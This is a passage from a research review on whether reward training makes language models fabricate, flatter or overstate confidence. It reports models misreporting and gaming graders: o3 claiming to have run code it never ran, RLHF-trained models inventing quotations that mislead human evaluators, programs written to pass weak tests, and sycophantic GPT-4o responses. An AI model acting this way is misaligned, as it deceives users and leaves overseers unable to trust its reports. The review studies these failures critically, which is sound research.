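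This replicates the earlier finding well, three years later and with different reward models. It also limits the claim, because the reward models favoured correction on most prompts even though every prompt contained a mistake to agree with. That share could be quite different in ordinary conversations, since the test prompts are artificial and the model wrote its responses under instructions to agree or correct.

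### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Confidence can be tested more cleanly than agreement, because the honest alternative can be the same answer with some doubt added. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and compared each response with a random high confidence score (7 to 10) attached to the same response with a random low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence version, even when the response was the one the benchmark marks as worse.

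This could teach a model to overstate its confidence, and the finished models did so. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. Before preference training, the ratings were spread out, but afterwards nearly all of them were high.

They also retrained a reward model to give higher scores for high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, then trained language models against it. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, calibration error was 6.44 percentage points lower than after ordinary training, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher. A control model trained with the same requests for confidence ratings but the ordinary reward model was less well calibrated, so the reward was at least part of the cause.

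The experiment used small models and explicit numbers, which chatbots rarely give unprompted. Preference data seldom contain such numbers either, so the reward models probably generalised from something else, such as an assertive tone. If so, they may also score "I think it was in autumn" lower than a definite date, but the experiment didn't test this.

More recent measurements also show that post-training makes models more confident, but not only through preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 open models from different stages of training on multiple-choice questions. Released models typically gave their chosen option a probability between 0.89 and 1, well above their accuracy. In the Tülu 3 models, however, confidence had already risen during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference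 training.

This firmness can make a model look less sycophantic than it is. Suppose a model prefers its own answer to the user's by 1 in log-odds, and the user's suggestion shifts the log-odds by 2 toward the user's answer, so the model switches. If post-training raises the initial lead to 5, the same shift doesn't change the answer. Yao and colleagues found that this larger lead largely explains why post-trained models change their answers less often when the user's claim comes with the question. It also makes a model less likely to give up a false answer when the user is right.

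### Models that became better at convincing people

If training teaches a model what fools a grader, people should find its wrong answers harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reading questions and programming problems. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model of human judgements. In the programming task, another model of the same size received a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, which imitates how people tend to check code.

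People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per reading question, and ten students had ten minutes per program. The last two columns cover only problems that both versions got wrong.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
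|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The accuracy of the models' answers barely changed. In one reading example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The untrained model also invented evidence, but less convincingly. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

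In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) cast serious doubt on the reading results. They examined the code and found that the reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. The model in training received a passage cut so short that, according to GPT-4o, about 86 to 88% of questions were unanswerable from what remained. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to tell whether it did. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, but their paper doesn't mention it.

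Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, this time giving both the model and its grader the full passage. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld part of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It didn't fall as the reward rose, so they concluded that reward hacking was absent there too. Requiring accuracy to fall is a strict definition of reward hacking, because if the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the increase must come from something other than accuracy.

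The replication covers one of the three settings and includes no human evaluators. It found smaller problems with the programming task, such as about a third of the prompts being cut off, but didn't rerun it. The results from human evaluators therefore remain evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more correct. But they are poor evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect, because few developers would deliberately hide the passage from both the model and the grader. Together, the two studies support the narrower claim that the outcome depends heavily on whether the grader can check the answer.

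### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has caused problems in deployed systems. The best-known case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

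*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes from a later, fuller account, in which OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that this, together with other changes, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

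The person who clicks thumbs-up is usually the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards favor sycophancy more when users rate responses to their own prompts than when someone else does, since users who hold a false belief will tend to prefer responses that agree with it. They didn't test the idea, but the GPT-4o case fits it.

User approval also helped the update get released. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but its good results in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, persuaded OpenAI to launch it. An evaluation that relies on the same kind of judgement as the training reward is likely to miss the faults that the reward encourages.

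This is unusually direct evidence, because OpenAI knew which rewards it had used. But its account concerns flattery and bad advice more than factual errors, and OpenAI reports no result from retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal. It also describes another reward that was working against sycophancy.

### Claims about actions that never happened

A model can also make false statements about its own work. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had claimed to run code that it had not run. A human rater or automated judge that sees only the response can't tell whether the code ran, and could score a false "I tested this" above an honest "I haven't tested this" because it is more reassuring.

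Other kinds of training could also lead a model to claim falsely that it ran code. A program that checks only the final number neither favours nor discourages the claim, but training can reinforce it along with the rest of a correct solution. The model might also have trained with a code tool, when such statements were true, and kept making them without the tool. Or it might have copied them from programmers, who often report having run their code.

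The claim is a rewarded falsehood only if the first of these explanations is right, and we can't tell from the claim alone whether it is. The grading problem, at least, should be easy to fix, because a developer can give the grader a log of the tools the model used.

### Wrong answer keys

A program that compares answers with a key is only as accurate as the key. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 14, but the key gives 12. A model tries the problem eight times and answers 14 six times, 12 once and 9 once. The answer 12 scores 1 and the rest score 0. The group's average is 0.125, so 12 has an advantage of +0.875 and each correct answer has an advantage of −0.125. Abstaining would also have scored 0. The program rewards the false answer for matching the key, even though nobody found it convincing.

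If the model had never answered 12, all eight scores would have been 0 and the question would have had no effect. Random typing errors in a key are therefore fairly harmless, because a model seldom reproduces them. Errors that the model already tends to make, such as a popular misconception or a common slip in a calculation, are worse. They are especially likely if another language model wrote the key, since the two models may tend to make the same errors.

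Faulty keys also matter more as models improve. Suppose each question has a single-answer key, 3% of the keys are wrong, and the model's errors are independent of the keys' errors and never match them. If the model is right 80% of the time, about 11% of its disagreements with the key occur because the key is wrong and the model is right. That share rises to about 36% at 95% accuracy and about 75% at 99%. A developer who keeps training on the questions that a strong model is marked wrong on could end up training largely on mistakes in the key.

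Tests for code can have the opposite fault from a wrong answer key, which rejects the correct answer and rewards one specific error. The two easiest tests in Wen and colleagues' programming task accept correct programs but also many wrong ones, so a model can pass with whichever wrong program is easiest to write.

Even well-known benchmarks contain such faults. *HalluLens* found wrong and outdated reference answers in TruthfulQA. But fault rates in public benchmarks are a poor guide to private training data, which could be cleaner, or much worse if a model generated the questions and nobody reviewed them.

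### Agreement that no grader preferred

Models can learn to agree with users before any grader compares their answers. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. This makes sense for a model trained on text, since a professor's claim is usually evidence about the answer.

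Giving in to a user's objection was different. When a user answered only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. But this tendency had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 series it peaked at that stage and fell with preference training, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. It may have arisen because the fine-tuning conversations contained many polite assistants who accepted corrections. These models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, so larger models in open conversation may behave differently.

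Preference training can also make a model agree with users more, even when no grader chose agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that preference training made Olmo 3 7B more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure, raising the rate from 12% to 32%. Yet only 11 of roughly 260,000 training pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 showed the model giving in to a false objection.

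The increase seems to have come from the models that wrote the responses. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred responses in much of the data, was 22.5 times as likely to give in as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. When the researchers trained on that part of the data alone, the rate reached 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's responses were preferred, it fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' rates of giving in predicted most of the variation in the result.

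No one had scored a false answer above an honest one in this data. The labels rewarded responses for resembling those of the larger model, so the trained model also picked up the larger model's readiness to give in. By the score-comparison test, the resulting false agreement isn't a rewarded falsehood, at least not in the examples the model trained on. Preference training caused the rise in false agreement, but the rise doesn't show that the falsehoods fooled a grader.

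The Qwen result also gives some support to the prediction that capability makes the problem worse. Among the ten post-trained models in the same study, larger ones were often more sycophantic. But of the five assistants in Sharma and colleagues' study, GPT-4 was the least affected when a user suggested an answer, so size alone doesn't reliably predict sycophancy.

### How often graders prefer the truth

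Preference training also removes many falsehoods. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the language model gave in to suggested answers and repeated users' mistakes less often. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, repeated mistakes and biased feedback increased. The same reward model can therefore increase or reduce these errors, depending on the prompts and the optimisation method.

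In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues told a model to write sycophantic responses to the hardest misconceptions, then used a grader to pick the best of 4,096 attempts at each. When the grader was Claude 2's reward model, about 75% of the chosen responses still endorsed the misconception. With a perfect grader, about 25% did, presumably because some sets of attempts contained no truthful response. In this deliberately difficult case, the grader's mistakes accounted for roughly two-thirds of the false responses chosen.

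## Whether post-training raises fabrication, and whether reward is the cause

Graders that prefer confident or agreeable answers could teach a model to fabricate, but finding this preference doesn't show that released models fabricate more because of it. A more direct check is to count fabrications in the same model before and after each stage of training. Naboulsi did this with citations, which suit this test because a cited work either exists or doesn't, and a grader can't tell which without looking it up.

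A rise in fabrication could have at least three explanations. The reward may favour an invented citation over an admission of ignorance. The model may make more claims per answer, so that more answers contain a false one. Or it may have learned to give answers in whatever form the user requests, even when it lacks the information to do so accurately. Only the first would mean that the falsehood itself was rewarded, although a reward for length or obedience could cause the other two.

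### Nine hundred questions in three cells

Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions are split evenly among US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each subject, 100 questions are about well-known works, such as scientific papers with at least 1,000 citations, and 100 are about real but obscure works that only 2 to 49 others have cited. The last 100 are unanswerable because they are about things that don't exist, so any citation a model gives is invented. Naboulsi searched four databases for each of these things and discarded any with a near match.

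The cells are meant to distinguish an inability to recall references from an incentive to invent them. If a model invents references only because it can't recall real ones, it should treat the obscure and unanswerable questions alike, since it can't recall a reference for either. If training rewards invention, Naboulsi argues, the model should treat them differently, because an honest answer looks different in each cell. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on the obscure questions.

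This reasoning is weaker than it appears. When a model has forgotten an obscure paper, its best honest answer is to say it doesn't know the paper, just as it is when the paper never existed. A grader who doesn't look up references would also score an invented one equally well in both cases. Rewards from such a grader could raise fabrication in both, so the prediction could fail even if the reward were the cause.

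The study used twelve open checkpoints, four from each of three models: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The four were the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model after DPO, and the final release, which had also been through reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers:

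- The bare question.
- The question with a request for at least two academic citations.
- The question with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation.
- The question with a request for at least three substantive paragraphs, which didn't mention sources.

An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was. An answer with no citations counted as free of fabrication.

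### Fabrication at each stage

Naboulsi estimates that, on the obscure questions, the share of answers with a fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. The next table covers all questions and prompts. Its last column is the approximate share of answers with citations that contain a fabrication, excluding the few answers whose citations were all impossible to verify.

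| Model | Stage | Answers with a citation | Answers with a fabrication | Fabrication among citing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| | SFT | 61.5% | 35.6% | 58% |
| | DPO | 79.8% | 51.1% | 64% |
| | Final | 80.3% | 52.8% | 66% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 49% |
| | SFT | 66.6% | 28.5% | 43% |
| | DPO | 84.1% | 40.7% | 48% |
| | Final | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |
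| OLMo 2 13B | Base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 64% |
| | SFT | 54.9% | 34.1% | 62% |
| | DPO | 76.1% | 49.4% | 65% |
| | Final | 76.3% | 48.9% | 64% |

Most of the rise comes from models citing more often. OLMo 2's base model cited something in only 5.3% of its answers and the final version in 76.3%, but about 64% of the citing answers from each contained a fabrication. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 was equally unreliable before and after post-training. Only the 8-billion-parameter version clearly got worse, and part of that could be because its citing answers went from about 1.2 citations each to 1.8, which gave each answer more chances to include a false one.

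This comparison is rough, because base models tend to continue a text instead of answering, and the few answers in which they cite something are probably unrepresentative. It still supports the explanation that post-trained models make more claims. The base models' low fabrication rates are also poor evidence of honesty, since a model that never cites anything would score 0%.

The increase in claims doesn't fully explain the rise, though. When asked about a paper that doesn't exist, a model should offer no citation, and something in post-training made the models offer one. The timing gives some indication of the cause. Between 60% and 68% of each model's total rise was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any grader had scored its answers. DPO added another 12 to 16 percentage points, and the last stage changed the rate by less than 2.

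A reward model therefore can't have directly caused most of the rise. Reward could still have caused it indirectly, if the example answers came from people or models that a grader had already rewarded for citing sources. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that habits from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data generally persist through the later stages, although they sometimes strengthen and sometimes weaken without a clear pattern. A habit of citing could persist in the same way. The additional rise during DPO is more suggestive of reward, but a model can also pick up habits from whichever model wrote the preferred answers, as Olmo 3 did with sycophancy.

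The study did not find the predicted larger rise in fabrication on obscure questions. The factor by which each stage multiplied the odds of fabrication was only 1.09 times as large for obscure questions as for well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). Naboulsi later noticed that the study had run only 12 of the 23 registered checkpoints, which gave it a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the planned size. Naboulsi then added three of the missing checkpoints, which raised that chance to 83%. The ratio fell to 0.93 (interval 0.86 to 1.01), so if anything, fabrication rose more slowly on obscure questions.

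That is reasonable evidence against the idea that the model fabricates selectively, where fabrication would help it most, but only weak evidence against the idea that the grader never checks citations. A grader that never checked them would give the model no incentive to be selective.

### Asking for citations

The largest effect in the study came from the prompt. These are Naboulsi's estimates for the original twelve checkpoints.

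| Checkpoints | Bare question | Citations requested | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The estimates adjust for differences between questions and between models. The raw rates follow the same pattern, falling from 15.8% to 2.5% for base models and rising from 39.5% to 68.9% for post-trained models.

Fabrication fell among the base models because they mostly stopped citing when Naboulsi asked them for citations, not because they were avoiding fabrication. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the three added checkpoints, was an exception. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as a post-trained model's would, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. The rise among post-trained models is the more robust finding, since it stays at about 40 points with all fifteen checkpoints, while the estimated fall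 among base models shrinks to 1.8 points.

Asking for citations also tends to make answers longer, so the fourth prompt was designed to control for length by asking for a long answer without mentioning sources. About 45.5% of the post-trained models' answers to this prompt contained a fabrication, 28.4 points fewer than when the prompt requested citations. Under the procedure Naboulsi had registered, the gap was only 12.6 points. That procedure accepted any citation that an automatic database search classified as real, but a blind check of 20 such citations found that 8 were fabricated. Naboulsi then had a language model re-examine 6,852 of them, which produced the larger figure. The larger figure corrects a known fault but relies more heavily on an imperfect judge, so I would treat the two figures as a rough range.

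Length alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the number of citations explains much more of it. Answers averaged 1.48 citations when the prompt requested them and 0.97 when it asked only for length. In the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, an odds ratio measures how differently base and post-trained models respond. Adjusting for the number of citations lowers it from 6.75 to 2.28. Naboulsi warns against reading the remaining difference as a separate tendency to fabricate, because the request changes how many citations a model gives.

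Learning to follow instructions explains the same pattern, even if training never rewarded an invented citation over an honest refusal. Suppose a model has learned to follow formatting instructions on questions where it can supply suitable sources. If a user then asks for two citations on a subject where it can supply none, it can follow the instruction only by inventing them.

The effect of the third prompt fits this explanation well. When a single sentence told the models that uncertainty was preferable to a wrong citation, the fabrication rate across all twelve checkpoints fell from 29.4% to 8.2% on obscure questions and from 55.0% to 13.9% on unanswerable ones. A model that invents sources when asked for them, and invents far fewer when told to admit uncertainty, is following its instructions in both cases. If the models had a strong general preference for inventing citations, one sentence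 should have reduced fabrication less, although a reward could also have taught them to behave differently under different instructions.

Obedience and reward can also be two parts of one explanation. If a grader scores two invented citations above "I can't find any" because the first answer follows the instruction, the grader is rewarding the model for a falsehood it produced by obeying. To know whether this happened, we would need the scores that graders gave both kinds of answer during training, which the study doesn't have.

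### A grader that counts citations

Naboulsi tested whether a crude grader would prefer the answers of models that fabricate more. The grader used only four surface features: the number of citations, whether they followed a standard format, and whether the author names and publication venues looked plausible. Naboulsi trained it on 14,400 Tülu 3 answers, half from base models and half from post-trained ones, with no information about whether any citation was real. On 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, each with one from the base model and one from the final version, it preferred the final version's answer 85.8% of the time.

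Nearly all of that preference was for more citations. In 904 pairs, both answers had the same number of citations, and the grader rated 856 of these pairs as ties. It preferred the final version in 38 and the base model in 10. Format, names and venues therefore made little difference when the counts were equal.

A grader that counts citations without checking them would favour the models that fabricate more. But the experiment used no human raters or working reward model, and the crude grader seems to have learned mainly that post-trained models' answers contain more citations.

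### How reliable the counts are

These rates come from a language model that searched the web and judged whether citations existed. To validate this method, Naboulsi labelled 150 citations by hand without seeing the model's judgments. With the sample weighted to resemble the full set, the model's judgments matched the hand labels 72% of the time, compared with 55% for labelling every citation real. In the sample, the model identified 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it labelled fabricated were in fact fabricated. Naboulsi was the only annotator, so the study can't show how often a second person would have agreed with the labels.

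The judge's labeling also shifted partway through the study. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of citations had barely changed. The share never returned to its earlier level. Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. A figure such as 56.7% is therefore approximate, but errors of this kind are unlikely to explain a rise to that level from 4.8%.

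Naboulsi's results also come only from fairly small open models. More capable models can fabricate less even when they are post-trained. Naboulsi cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%.

In the remaining experiment, Naboulsi trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to distinguish true general statements from false ones in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Given one real citation and one fabricated one, the probe ranked them correctly 43% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A second probe, trained on citations and tested on citations from different questions, was correct 89% of the time. A measure of question difficulty did little better than chance, so the second probe wasn't simply detecting hard questions.

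The model's activations therefore carry some information about which citations are fabricated. If the model could use that information, it could in principle leave those citations out, and ignorance alone would no longer explain why it includes them. But a classifier may find patterns the model doesn't use, and Naboulsi tested only one small, compressed model. The experiment also can't show whether a reward had anything to do with the fabrication.

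### More confidence and more claims in other models

In OpenAI's 2023 calibration charts for GPT-4, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training. The charts cover only those two points, so they can't be used to identify which stage of post-training widened the gap. Yao and colleagues' results for Tülu 3 are a reason not to assume it was reinforcement learning.

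*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured confident errors at every stage. In Tülu 3 8B they peaked in the final release, at 3.83%, which is 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% above the rate after DPO. This seems to conflict with Naboulsi's results for the same model, in which the last stage hardly changed fabrication. The two studies may have counted different things. Confident errors can increase because a model becomes more confident, even if it is wrong no more often, and *The Alignment Paradox* reports that probabilities sharpened at every stage. It calls the confident errors a failure of "unconstrained reward optimization", but a rise from one checkpoint to the next doesn't show that any reward favoured a false answer.

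*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) offers evidence that sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on outputs that were already likely, can happen without such a reward. It scored a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,000 questions about facts the model had hallucinated during reinforcement learning. The average score rose from 69.4 to about 79 over the first few checkpoints, then levelled off. The paper attributes the rise to sharpening and the levelling off to the lack of a reward signal. If that is right, reinforcement learning can entrench a hallucination as a side effect, which is another alternative to the idea that the reward favours falsehood.

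OpenAI also reported a rise in outright hallucination when it released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. Its *o3 and o4 mini system card* compares them with the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. Willison (2025) reproduced the results and noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test. The last column below assumes both published rates are shares of all the questions.

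| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

On that assumption, o3 attempted 29 percentage points more of the questions than o1 did, giving 12 points more correct answers and 17 points more hallucinations. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 tends to make more claims overall, so it makes more accurate and more inaccurate ones. If one point were deducted for each hallucination, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26, despite o3's higher accuracy. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world.

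PersonQA therefore supports the view that some models hallucinate more because they attempt more questions, but it doesn't explain why o3 attempts more than o1. A reward that never gives credit for abstaining is an obvious candidate, but o1 and o3 are different models, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about their training to isolate any one cause.

### Unanswerable questions and the loss of abstention

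Unanswerable questions are a cleaner test, because the honest response is always to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 of them, drawn from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and some leave out necessary information. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose of a drug at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight.

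Kirichenko and colleagues tested the same Tülu 3 stages as Naboulsi. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell after the final reinforcement learning stage. The exception was questions with missing information, where abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the fine-tuning examples included too few such questions.

This need not contradict the citation study, even though abstention improved at the same stages where fabricated citations became more common. Naboulsi counted any answer without a citation as free of fabrication, so a base model could do well without ever admitting ignorance. A post-trained model can be better at declining some kinds of unanswerable question and still be more likely to invent a reference. Tülu 3's last stage used mathematics and instructions that a program could check. Such training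 gives little incentive to abstain and no particular incentive to cite, which fits both the fall in abstention and the flat rate of fabricated citations.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Letting one of them reason longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention either failed to improve or got worse. The reasoning models often supplied missing information, and they sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can, to some extent, internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

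Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a reward biased towards definite answers is responsible. But developers had made both reasoning models by fine-tuning them on worked examples from other models, so neither was rewarded for its own reasoning. If a reward did cause the habit, it did so in the models that wrote the examples, and these two learned it by imitation. Something similar could have happened during the supervised fine-tuning in Naboulsi's study, so a rise at that stage doesn't entirely rule out reward as a cause.

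Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, because they trained the models themselves and published the reward. They used reinforcement learning to train four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had answers. The reward was ordinary binary grading, with no credit for "I don't know".

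Training made every model less likely to abstain. On a set of 600 word problems that people had made unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. In one example, someone wrote a set of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erased one. The task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest, but Song and colleagues had deleted the set's starting number from the problem. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

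The results for the other four models are less informative because most of them rarely abstained even before the training. Their initial refusal rates, averaged over the unanswerable test sets, were between 0 and 20%, so a drop to nearly zero was sometimes a small change.

Two of the explanations for the rise in citations fit this result poorly. Each response had to end in a single answer, so the models couldn't have fabricated more just by making more claims. The prompt also told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know, so a model that followed instructions more closely should have abstained more. Sharpening remains possible, since a model that usually guesses and sometimes abstains would abstain less if training concentrated probability on its most likely response.

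Song and colleagues' second experiment makes sharpening an unlikely explanation. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave 1 point for "I don't know" on those. After this training, the Qwen model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after the ordinary training. It also abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, instead of 9%, though they were unlike anything in its training. Both versions started from the same model and used the same method, but the ordinary training never gave a point for abstaining.

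Along with this improvement, the same model's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics problems and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition set. The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a rate of 99% could mean that the model had learned to recognise its limits, or that it now refused most questions that didn't look like its training problems. The smallest model hardly changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, and needed 30% before it abstained reliably. Song and colleagues also changed the training problems and the reward together. Experiments that alter only the penalty for a wrong answer separate the effects of the two more cleanly.

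The result is good evidence that a reward can sustain guessing, at least in small models on questions with missing information. It is much weaker evidence about invented citations. Song and colleagues' grader never scored a wrong answer above an abstention, so it reinforced rewarded guessing, whereas the reward explanation for citations requires a grader that favors the invented one.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always increase fabrication, either. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) counted classes and functions that appeared in a model's output but not in the reference output. The average output had 21.6 of these invented items after supervised fine-tuning and 18.6 after further training with GRPO, a statistically significant fall across 68 test regulations. The paper attributes the fall to the reward functions, which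 presumably gave outputs with invented items a lower score. But the fall was only about 14%, so most of the invented items remained even with this more suitable reward.

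## What happens when a wrong answer costs more than abstaining

Song and colleagues changed the training problems along with the reward. A more direct test is to train the same model twice on the same questions and change only the reward. Both runs share the starting weights, the prompt and any general effect of reinforcement learning, such as sharpening. If the difference in how often they guess is too large to be chance, it must come from the reward. Because the experimenters set the reward, nobody has to infer which reward a company used.

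### One model, two rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which under GRPO has the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0. Their three-valued reward gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The training questions came from CRAG, a set of short factual questions, and the models were prompted to answer "I don't know" if unsure.

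The three-valued reward is the +1, −1 and 0 scoring from the eight-answer example. Because an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer but lower than a correct one, this reward can encourage the model to abstain on questions it can't answer and to answer those it can. Wei and colleagues saw both trends during training.

The table averages results over CRAG and three other question sets that the models hadn't trained on. In half the tests, the prompt also contained retrieved documents. The abstention rates come from subtraction.

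| Model and prompt | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, question only | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama, with documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen, question only | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
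| | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | None | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| | Binary | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| | Three-valued | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention in every case, even though the prompt still invited it. It didn't always increase the number of wrong answers. Llama with documents gave fewer after binary training because its accuracy rose by 14.5 points. The model had learned more answers and almost stopped abstaining on the rest, but a developer who looked only at the error rate could conclude that the training had reduced hallucination.

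The three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points compared with the binary reward, but it prevented three to eight wrong answers for each correct one it lost. The abstentions were also selective. On CRAG with documents, the Llama model abstained from 24% of all questions but from 84.5% of a hard subset that almost no method answered correctly. The model trained with the binary reward got nearly all of that subset wrong.

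### When the model stops answering

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *KARL* with the same two models and 19,200 training questions from Natural Questions, another set of short factual questions. They also tested their own remedy, called KARL. These are the results on held-out questions from the same set.

| Model | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
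| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | Binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| | Three-valued | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| | Binary | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| | Three-valued | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

The binary reward again drove abstention to zero, and in Llama this happened early in training. The drop was more striking in Qwen, which had abstained from almost a third of the questions beforehand.

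The three-valued reward caused the opposite problem. Qwen's share of correct answers fell by about half. With the smallest training batches, Llama soon abstained on every question and couldn't recover, because a group made up entirely of abstentions provides no training signal.

Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If seven responses are wrong and one is "I don't know", the abstention has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions are the most common of those that affect abstention, so training pushes the model towards abstaining in general before it learns the answers it is capable of learning.

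KARL changes the reward according to how the model is doing on each question:

1. The model gives eight responses, and a grader marks each one.
2. If at least one response is correct, the correct ones score +1, while wrong answers and abstentions both score −1.
3. If no response is correct, abstentions score +1 and wrong answers −1.
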